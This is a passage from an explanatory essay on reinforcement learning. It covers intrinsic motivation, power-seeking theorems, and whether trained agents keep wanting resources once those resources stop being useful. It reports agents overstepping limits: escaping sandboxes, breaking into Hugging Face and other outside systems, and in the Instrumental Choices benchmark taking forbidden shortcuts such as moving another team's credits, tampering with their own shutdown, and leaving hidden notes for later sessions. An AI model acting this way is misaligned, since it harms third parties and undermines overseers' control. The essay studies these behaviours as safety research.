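Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Agents with the new bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next state scored 400. These agents ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, an unplanned case of the noisy-television problem. The game sometimes repeated their last action at random, so they could never predict whether the next step would take them through the doorway.

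Random network distillation does not completely solve the noisy-television problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in which the agent carries a noisy television through a maze and can watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave its highest bonuses for watching, probably because static rarely repeats a picture, so the predictor's error stays high.

Once agents with the new bonus had collected the game rewards they could reliably get, they began to seek out danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they are hard to get into, so the agents had seen them less often than safe ones. An observer who watched only for risk-taking might infer that the Breakout agent had a drive to survive and that this one had a drive to destroy itself, although both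 were seeking novelty.

The bonus also didn't teach agents to save keys for later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. To finish the level, an agent must leave two easy doors shut, giving up the immediate reward for opening them, so that it has keys for the last two. The agents rarely found this strategy. Scores improved greatly when the researchers lengthened the horizon for the game reward by raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, but fell when they then did the same for the bonus.

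### Empowerment

Curiosity rewards an agent for reaching what it can't yet predict. Empowerment rewards it for being where its actions make a difference. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), Klyubin and colleagues named the idea in 2005. The empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions and $S'$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the choice of action reveals about the later state, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Here the agent's action is the message sent, and the later state is the message received.

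Mutual information is the difference between two uncertainties, $H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once the action is known. If a vehicle is at a crossroads where four controls reliably lead down four different roads, the first term is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and the second is 0, so the vehicle has 2 bits of empowerment. In a dead end where every control leaves it in place, both terms are 0, so empowerment is 0. On ice that sends it down one of the four roads at random whatever it does, both terms are 2 bits, so empowerment is also 0.

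A television that changes channels at random is therefore worthless to this agent, but a remote control that reliably selects any of 16 channels is worth 4 bits, twice as much as the crossroads. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that such an agent could stay in a small area if it can switch between many states there. Channel capacity depends only on what the agent could do, so an agent rewarded for capacity alone has a reason to drive to the crossroads but not to take any of the roads.

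Empowerment was meant to cover very different motives. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists accumulating money, becoming the leader of a gang, staying healthy and keeping a good blood sugar level among the drives it might unify. All of them widen what an agent can do. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains that, in a world without chance, an agent that maximizes empowerment moves to the state from which it can reach the most future states within a preset number of actions.

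An empowerment reward would make the delivery vehicle seek fuel with no set point, but only up to a limit that depends on how far ahead it looks. If it looks ten steps ahead and the state records only its position, fuel for ten steps is enough to reach every place it could get to in that time, so an eleventh unit adds nothing. If it looked a hundred steps ahead, it would seek much more. The designer would be rewarding open options directly, whereas arguments about instrumental convergence concern agents that keep their options open for the sake of some other goal.

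### What happens when the bonus stops

An empowerment reward doesn't shrink with repetition. A crossroads worth 2 bits on the first visit is still worth 2 bits on the thousandth, so an agent that keeps earning the reward has a reason to keep coming back. The motive is durable only in the sense that the designers keep supplying the reward.

Curiosity bonuses usually fade. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes this as a serious drawback of random network distillation, because the predictor eventually adapts so well that the bonus disappears. Burda and colleagues saw the effect in agents that received only the bonus. The agents' game scores rose while objects such as keys were new to them, then became inconsistent because the agents gained nothing from repeating the same behavior. Unlike hunger, which returns a few hours after a meal, this kind of curiosity returns only if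 the world changes or the predictor forgets.

Trainers can also switch off the bonus and freeze the network. As Turner points out, a trained policy runs without reward, so the exploring may well continue. It is less clear what the agent would then be seeking. During training, the predictor kept track of which streets were new, and the policy had no direct access to it. Unless the policy has memory or some other way to recognize novelty, it may keep visiting the streets that were earning the bonus when training ended, even after they become familiar, which would be closer to a habit than to curiosity.

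An agent that plans can also keep its motive to explore because it judges plans by its learned estimate of value. If that estimate has become high for unfamiliar places, it will stay high after the bonus ends. Further training would normally correct it, since *Reward Function Design* explains that training tends to bring the estimate close to the true reward. An experimenter could test this by continuing to train the agent with the bonus set to zero. If the agent kept exploring long after exploration no longer brought any reward, the case for a motive independent of the bonus would be much stronger.

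The Mario experiments don't settle whether the motive to explore persists without a curiosity bonus. Agents that had explored one level out of curiosity did better on a similar new level than agents starting from scratch, so their skills carried over. But they were still receiving the bonus on the new level, and their motive may have depended on it.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

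Sometimes designers want a bonus that speeds up learning and leaves no motive behind. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to construct one, with a method called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and pays the agent

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

on top of its ordinary reward. When these payments are discounted and added up, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same weight. If the potentials are bounded and the task never ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. A payment that is the same for every policy can't change which policy is best.

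Suppose the potential is the number of units of fuel in the tank, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A parked vehicle with 10 units fills up to 20 and earns $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$. From then on it pays 2 at every step for holding 20 units, which comes to a discounted total of 18, and it ends up at −10. If it never fills up, it pays 1 at every step, and this also adds up to −10. A flat bonus of 10 for filling up would have no such later cost and could make an unnecessary stop worthwhile. (In a task that does end, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, or the agent profits from finishing with a full tank.)

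Singh and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora that shaping amounts to giving the agent different initial value estimates, whose effect disappears as it learns. They conclude that shaping rewards differ from animals' intrinsic rewards, which persist as hunger does. But the guarantee that shaping has no lasting effect covers only the best policy. A network whose training ends early, or that can't represent that policy, may keep some of the preference that shaping encouraged.

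### Why an outer search would install drives

If evolution favours only reproduction, a single reward for offspring might seem to be enough. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show why it would serve a limited learner badly. Their framework contains two searches, one inside the other. An agent $A$ learns in an environment $E$ from some reward function $r$, which produces a life history $h$. A separate fitness function $F$, which the agent never sees, then scores the whole life. The outer search looks for the reward function with the highest average score across environments:

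$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

In their first experiment, simulated agents lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which an agent was not hungry, but agents could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Every function that beat the best reward based on eating alone penalized thirst. But agents that valued not being thirsty too highly drank so much that they ate too little.

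A second experiment put the food in boxes. An agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else, so the agent spent the first half of the run moving between empty boxes and opening them. When food appeared, the agent was ready to eat it immediately, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contained food.

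The difference was larger when the food kept changing place. In the later paper by Singh and colleagues, an agent searched three corridors for a worm it could see only when it reached it. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average, agents that moved at random caught about 61, and agents with the best reward function caught about 409. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a bonus for actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place. The bonus was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. It is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. Unlike the curiosity bonuses above, it builds up again whenever the agent stays away, somewhat like hunger.

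Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied how far the agent could plan. Here the agent could see the worm, which was never more than eight steps from being eaten. An agent that planned eight steps ahead did as well with a reward for eating alone as with any other reward, so the extra bonus didn't help. An agent that didn't plan at all acted randomly under any reward. For agents in between, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two or more steps further ahead. This result suggests that longer foresight weakens the case for building in drives.

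Limited memory matters as well as limited foresight. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, they let the agent plan with no practical limit. Rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing, while with the best reward function it ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153. The bonus partly made up for a poor memory, and would presumably help an agent with a good memory less.

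These experiments give the clearest computational account of why evolution would produce drives. Animals can't foresee how each drink of water will affect their number of descendants, so a reward for drinking helps them behave as if they could. The experiments are also very simple. The researchers chose which features a reward function could depend on and searched small sets of candidate functions almost exhaustively.

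Other simulations let reward functions change over generations. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reports that rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and that rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) used no explicit fitness score. The simulated creatures inherited reward settings from their mothers, adjusted them through experience and passed them on. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards had encouraged. So a population can acquire and lose motives without a designer defining success, although Bailey supplied the rule for updating the rewards.

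Ordinary RL training keeps the reward function fixed, so it performs only the inner search. Developers who try several bonuses and keep the one that produces the best agent are doing the outer search by hand. But the drive they select is part of the reward function, and a frozen agent stops receiving reward when training ends, whereas an animal's reward system keeps working throughout its life.

Some of the reasons for building in curiosity may not apply to artificial agents. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that a kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch, while a robot cat can copy the network of one that already hunts. Agents that pool their experience may need little curiosity. Those that do need it could learn it from the task reward, and might look curious without valuing information for its own sake. Such an agent should stop exploring when it has nothing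 left to gain from it. The essay cites GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as a capable system whose designers built in no such drives. This is good evidence that a capable system doesn't need these drives, but it doesn't rule out that training could produce them anyway.

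## The case that long training turns useful means into lasting wants

Homeostatic and curious agents have their motives because designers wrote them into the reward. Some researchers expect long training to produce lasting motives without this help. In their view, an agent that earns reward only for finishing a task can come to value whatever helped it finish, such as fuel, money or access to a computer, and may still value those things when the task is over. The argument has five steps:

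1. Long tasks give reward rarely and late. The delivery vehicle, for example, earns nothing until it reaches the depot.
2. Agents that reliably secure fuel and other intermediate goods along the way succeed more often.
3. Training strengthens whatever inside the network made them do so.
4. A general tendency to value those goods is a simple way to produce that behaviour.
5. A general tendency doesn't depend on the goods being useful, so it can outlive their use.

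Ordinary RL already implies that training reinforces useful means, such as getting fuel. The dispute is about whether the network learns a general tendency to seek them, because it could instead learn to seek fuel only when it has somewhere to go.

### A value that outlasts its reason

Many RL algorithms train a value function, usually a network that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards from the agent's current situation. Suppose the vehicle must fill its tank now to earn a reward of 1 at the depot twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a full tank is worth $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, while an empty one is worth nothing. With a factor of 0.9, the full tank is worth only about 0.12.

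When the trips end, the true value of fuel drops to zero. The network's estimate may not, depending on which rule it learned:

| Situation | True value | Estimate if the rule is "fuel is good" | Estimate if the rule is "fuel is good when a trip remains" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tank, trip ahead | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Empty tank, trip ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full tank, no trips left | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

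If the situation in the last row never came up in training, both rules fit equally well. An agent that chooses actions by the first rule will keep filling its tank. It may even drive to a pump it has never used, because the estimate attaches to having fuel from any pump.

Nothing corrects the mistake if training stops with the last trip. Further training would correct it, but perhaps slowly. Many algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. If the vehicle stands idle with a full tank, it receives no reward and its next situation looks the same, so an update changes the estimate $V$ to

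$$V + \alpha(0 + \gamma V - V) = V\,(1 - \alpha(1-\gamma))$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Even at the highest learning rate, a discount factor of 0.99 means that each update removes only 1% of the estimate, which takes 69 updates to halve. With a discount factor of 0.9 it takes seven. The longer horizon makes the leftover value both larger and slower to fade. An algorithm that learns from the total reward of complete episodes would correct it sooner, since that total is zero.

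Many policy-gradient methods use the value function only during training. In those methods, the overly general rule would have to be in the policy itself, as a tendency to refuel whenever possible, which an observer would find harder to distinguish from a habit.

### How a learned value could become a desire

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a kind of agent in which a learned value acts as a desire. He imagines that the agent starts with no desires and that a "little demon", which stands for the learning algorithm, edits them. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring −5 points of reward, the demon notices the gap and lowers the desire.

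The demon knows nothing about the world, so it relies on rules of thumb. When an unexpected reward arrives, it might raise the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. A vehicle that is thinking about a full tank at that moment could come to desire full tanks and change its plans accordingly.

Byrnes adds a principle he calls "Finders Keepers": the first desire that predicts a reward accurately tends to stay, because once the predicted reward matches the actual one, the learning process has nothing left to correct. He uses this to explain why someone who likes candy need not start craving the brain signals that candy produces, even after learning about them. The same reasoning suggests that if a network first learns "fuel is good", and that rule predicts every reward in training, nothing in training would push the network to replace it with a more careful rule.

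### Soares's argument from skill

Soares (2023) says in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense, whatever goes on inside it. Byrnes, by contrast, uses "desire" to mean a part of the agent's internal machinery.

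Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that changed its aim at each one would seldom finish, so an agent that finishes reliably must keep returning to some target. Soares considers this close to a tautology, although he treats wanting as a matter of degree. He concludes that AI systems will act more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks, and that we should be very surprised to get the skill without the wanting.

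Soares also claims that the target needn't be the one the trainers chose, and admits that he offers even less argument for this. His example is human evolution. Wanting good meals and admiring friends once led people to have more descendants, but people later invented birth control. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the supporting material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the example. Evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals, when it could have given them a single drive for descendants and left them to seek hot meals as a means to that end.

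Persisting towards a given goal is different from having standing wants of one's own. A delivery vehicle that finds a way round a flooded road is persistent. If it hoards fuel when it has nothing to deliver, it may have a standing want. Soares's argument about obstacles supports only persistence, since it applies equally to a vehicle that tries everything to deliver a parcel but stops as soon as the customer cancels.

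The argument for lasting wants relies heavily on evolution, which is more like the outer search for a reward function than like ordinary RL training. Some rats pressed a lever for a cue even after the sugar water paired with it had become repellent. They are a closer parallel to ordinary training because they had learned to like the cue.

In a review posted under Soares's essay, Byrnes accepts the link between long-horizon skill and wanting but says it doesn't show that humanity is doomed. An AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could override the first when they conflict. Or its persistence might not extend to turning against its developers in new situations. Developers could also avoid building AIs that pursue long-horizon goals on their own, for example by keeping people involved in the work.

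### Persistence in the long-horizon models of 2026

AI developers have reported marked persistence in language-model agents, systems in which a language model acts through tools over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying, sometimes by going outside its limits, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI suspended access to the model while it added safeguards.

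The company says the model took its unwanted actions "in pursuit of the user's goal", which means it was persisting towards a goal it had been given. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Some of the overreach may therefore have come from forgetting a limit rather than from a want that conflicted with it.

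In a more serious incident that followed in July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed. The agents rarely gave up. The 898 test tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

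OpenAI described the main model involved as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to the news site CyberScoop. The incident therefore can't show that long tasks produce persistence by themselves, but it does show that an agent's persistence can extend well beyond what its developers intended.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents took part. The researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the participants had written down. Ninety-seven cited access to the program that would score their tests, or information about it. Sixty-six cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. An agent could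 have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to inspect the labels closely. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information that could help only the others.

According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, information and other broadly useful capabilities for the group. This is the closest thing to a standing want in the reports, because the agents no longer sought these things for their own tasks. But the group was still trying to pass the tests, and more access might have helped it. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another, and it believes their unauthorized cooperation grew out of training that taught models to work together. One agent that coordinated much of the group's work seemed to lose interest in the intrusion when others found no way to use it against the tests, as one would expect if the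 agent valued access only as a means.

Many agents also continued for days after they had found the correct answers. They had a reason to continue, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Their behavior looks like seeking that persisted after it had stopped being useful only because they in fact gained nothing by it.

The incident fits the claim that training strengthens useful means. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in one training run increasingly looked for unintended ways around restrictions and missing tools, which sometimes earned them reward. The agents did similar things in the later tests, where these workarounds could still be useful. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

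In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of a customer product. This doesn't rule out a lasting want, since a hungry person can also obey a sign that forbids eating. But if the agents had such a want, the instructions and software could largely keep them from acting on it.

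In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, even when this could cause harm, though in some cases they tried to stop.

The 2026 reports are much better evidence that models persist towards a given goal than that they have lasting wants. They also rely heavily on what the models wrote while reasoning, which can be misleading. Anthropic had earlier accepted Claude's written statements that it was in a simulation, but after further experiments Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A better test for lasting wants would be to give the same agents a task in which extra access is useless and see whether they still try to get it.

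### Whether the network learns the condition too

The argument for lasting wants is weakest where it assumes that a network will learn that fuel is good but not that this holds only when a trip remains. A capable learner may learn both. Byrnes notes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a learner without an animal's built-in hunger mechanism could learn from reward alone that eating is good when hungry and bad when full. It would need more trial and error, which long training provides.

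The more often training includes situations where the condition matters, the more strongly it pushes a network to learn the condition. Suppose the network gives every full tank the same value. If one full tank in a hundred comes after the last trip, the value with the smallest average squared error is about 0.81, which is badly wrong only in that one case. If half of them do, the best single value is about 0.41, which is wrong by about 0.41 every time. Telling the two situations apart would then reduce the error much more. If no full tank in training comes after the last trip, learning the distinction would not reduce the error at all.

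A larger network has more capacity to represent both the fuel and the trip, but size alone doesn't make it use the distinction between them if training doesn't require it. The agent also needs some sign that a trip is its last.

Simplicity seems to favour "fuel is good", because that rule uses one fact about the situation while the conditional rule has to combine two. For an agent that plans, though, it may be simplest to want only the delivery. If the agent already keeps track of its trips, it can work out when fuel would help, and a separate liking for fuel would be an extra thing to learn. The worm experiments by Sorg and colleagues support this, since agents that could plan far enough ahead gained nothing from an added reward. But planning takes computation, and a stored liking for fuel saves the agent from repeating it. Lasting wants therefore seem more likely in agents that can't look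 far enough ahead to see what a resource is for.

Long tasks can also teach an agent when to stop gathering a resource. On the last stretch of a trip, the vehicle needs only enough fuel to reach the depot. If the agent can detect that the end is near, and extra stops delay it, training can teach it to drive past the pumps. So the length of the task may matter less than whether training includes situations where the agent has more than it needs, which is why experiments with unneeded keys in simulated mazes are relevant. In language models, it is harder to say which means training will reinforce, because trainers often give a whole attempt a single score.

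OpenAI is now trying to teach its models a condition of this kind by expanding training that rewards them for recognizing that a task is broken or impossible and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the models learn to persist only while a task can be solved, they should also stop on impossible tasks unlike those in training. But they might learn only to recognize the training examples, in which case they could keep going when a new task is impossible in some other way.

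## The case that agents seek resources only while they are useful

Training may also leave the delivery vehicle with no desire for fuel itself. If it refuels only to deliver parcels, it should stop seeking fuel once the deliveries are over.

In the best-known version of this view, *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The word is confusing because, unlike hunger, these tendencies require only a goal and the ability to plan for it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win. It has a reason to stay on only until the game ends, because it can't win if someone switches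 it off before then.

A few goals give an AI little reason to stockpile resources. For example, LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012. Some things, he wrote, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can have a use for something and still not pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

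### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are best for most reward functions an agent might have in a given environment.

A cut-down version of their main example fits the vehicle. At a fork, it can enter a yard where its owner switches it off for good, or take a road that leads to a depot and a garage. It can stay at the depot or the garage forever, or move between them. Suppose that it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so that nothing matters except where it ends up. If the three places carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to hand them out:

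| Yard (off) | Depot | Garage | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Yard |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Yard |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Road |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Road |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Road |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Road |

The road is the better choice in four of the six cases, whatever the particular numbers are. For every reward function that makes the yard the best place to end up, swapping the yard's reward with the depot's gives another that makes the road the better choice. The garage adds further cases in which the road is better. With 99 places beyond the fork and a different reward for each, the yard would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

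Turner and his co-authors define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each place's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the yard has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The depot has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the vehicle can choose the better of two places from there. Unlike empowerment, power depends on options only through the rewards they might bring.

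The horizon matters in this theory too. In the full example, the agent also chooses between a larger and a smaller room. With a discount factor of 0, it considers only the next reward, so it is equally likely to prefer either room if rewards are equally distributed across states. The larger room's extra choices are an advantage only when the agent looks further ahead.

The proofs cover agents that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states. They show that such agents tend to avoid shutdown when the objective is average reward. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that these agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

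"Most" here also means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, but agents are not trained by shuffling rewards. The designers of a delivery vehicle choose its reward function, and they could choose one that makes the yard attractive at the end of the day. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so a count of the values it might have had is weak evidence of what it will do. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would rather go there than stay in the world. If that is true, there is an easy way to get agents to retire. If instead a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

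### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are seldom optimal, and two later papers try to account for this. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider several ways of making decisions, from optimal to random, including choices informed by learning. They find that an agent needn't be optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough that its decision procedure is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can direct it toward different outcomes.

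Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received during training. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutting down in a new situation where it can choose whether to do so.

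According to the previous section's argument, the goals that fit the vehicle's training could include having a full tank for its own sake. The theorem is about what an agent does with a goal it has already learned, so it allows for such a goal but gives no reason to expect it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far we can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. He imagines a planner that maximizes expected utility, with goals drawn at random and no outcome favoured in advance. Each position it might reach offers a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the planner is more likely than not to choose it. If that position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the planner is almost certain to choose it. Money and computing power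 might widen the range in this way, since they help with nearly any goal, though Tarsney admits that the claim is heavily idealized.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of 5/6 of the time. If it wants only one outcome, it does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither option is simply more powerful, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose from the idea that agents seek power unless we know more about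 its goals.

Tarsney concludes that the assumption that agents seek power by default is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal. The assumption may be of little use in a crowded world where even the strongest agents can't hope for such power and trying to get it is risky.

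None of these results implies that an agent will keep seeking a resource that is no longer useful. In Tarsney's model, utility depends only on final outcomes, and fuel matters only if it changes which outcomes the vehicle can reach. Once there are no more trips, a full tank is worth no more to the vehicle than an empty one, unless it values a full tank in itself. Tarsney's random planner breaks ties by chance, so it would stop at a pump half the time if stopping had no downside, and would drive past if it had any.

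### The Instrumental Choices benchmark

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether language-model agents behave like this. They built seven office-style tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the rules forbid the shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The other shortcuts are:

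- disabling the controls that are about to end a training run
- tampering with the scheduled shutdown of the agent's own machine
- submitting a job from a more privileged account
- overriding a maintenance stop
- dipping into a restricted reserve to pass an audit
- leaving hidden notes for future sessions

The prompt gives the goal but not the shortcut, which the agent has to discover in the files, logs and tools. A program then checks the system's state to see whether the agent finished the task and whether it used the shortcut, so the scoring doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

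Ten models from seven developers attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The researchers counted 86 of these, or 5.1%, as positive. The program detected 84, and the researchers added the other two after reading the records. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the positive runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The tasks about cloud credits, the maintenance stop and the agent's own machine accounted for 73 of the 86.

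Each condition covers 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the first and last counts below directly, and the others follow from the differences and the total they report:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
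| Critical stakes plus existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

By far the largest increase came from blocking the official route, which made the shortcut necessary to finish the task. Telling the agent that success was critical changed nothing. This pattern is more consistent with an agent that considers what an action will achieve than with one that responds to alarming language.

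Most agents still didn't break the rules. With the official route blocked, they completed only 12% of the tasks. In one run of the credits task, GPT-5.5 scaled down the service, requested an extension, reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model, took the same steps but then transferred the 500 credits from another team, saying that finance could reconcile the books later.

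The shortcut was useful in seven of the eight conditions, but agents took it in only 85 of the 1,470 runs under those conditions, or just under 6%. Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it actually pursues, and in these runs the two usually differed. Agents were more likely to take the shortcut when it was useful, but in most runs they followed the rules or found the official route sufficient, and so did not take it.

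The researchers also had three language models review the records of all 86 cases, and a further AI-assisted review followed. In 83 cases, the records supported the reading that the agent took the shortcut to get the task done, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. The other three look like scoring errors. In two, the program seems to have counted a command that read a file as an attempt to alter one. Both came from the blocked condition, so excluding them would lower its count from 37 to 35, which hardly affects the comparison.

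### Taking the usefulness away

The comparison between the two permitted conditions comes closest to the first of the five tests, in which the experimenter makes a resource useless. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in one run when it didn't, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. The rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions, so obedience can't explain the difference.

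In the permitted but useless condition, the models could take credits, access or time on a machine with little downside. A model with a strong general appetite for these resources would probably have taken them, but these models almost never did. For these models and tasks, the result favours instrumental behaviour over drives.

This evidence is less decisive about habit. In most of the cases the audit supported, agents tried the official route before the shortcut, and often switched because the official route had stalled or failed. A model might have learned to reach for another tool whenever it gets stuck, without working out each time what the tool would do. Such a routine would also rarely appear where the shortcut solved no problem. Distinguishing it from planning would require a test in which the agent gets stuck and can see that the shortcut won't help.

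The count of one also pools seven quite different shortcuts. Only some of the tasks offered anything like computing credits, so an appetite for them would have had few chances to appear. With three runs for each combination of model, task and condition, a weak or occasional tendency could easily go unnoticed. Even if all 210 runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would allow a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

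The tasks were also short. Agents could exchange at most 160 messages and work for at most 30 minutes, and they kept no memory between tasks. If wants accumulate over long periods of work, tasks this short are unlikely to reveal them. The experiment does test for wants a model acquired in training, but it didn't vary that training, so it can't show whether training on longer RL tasks would have changed the result.

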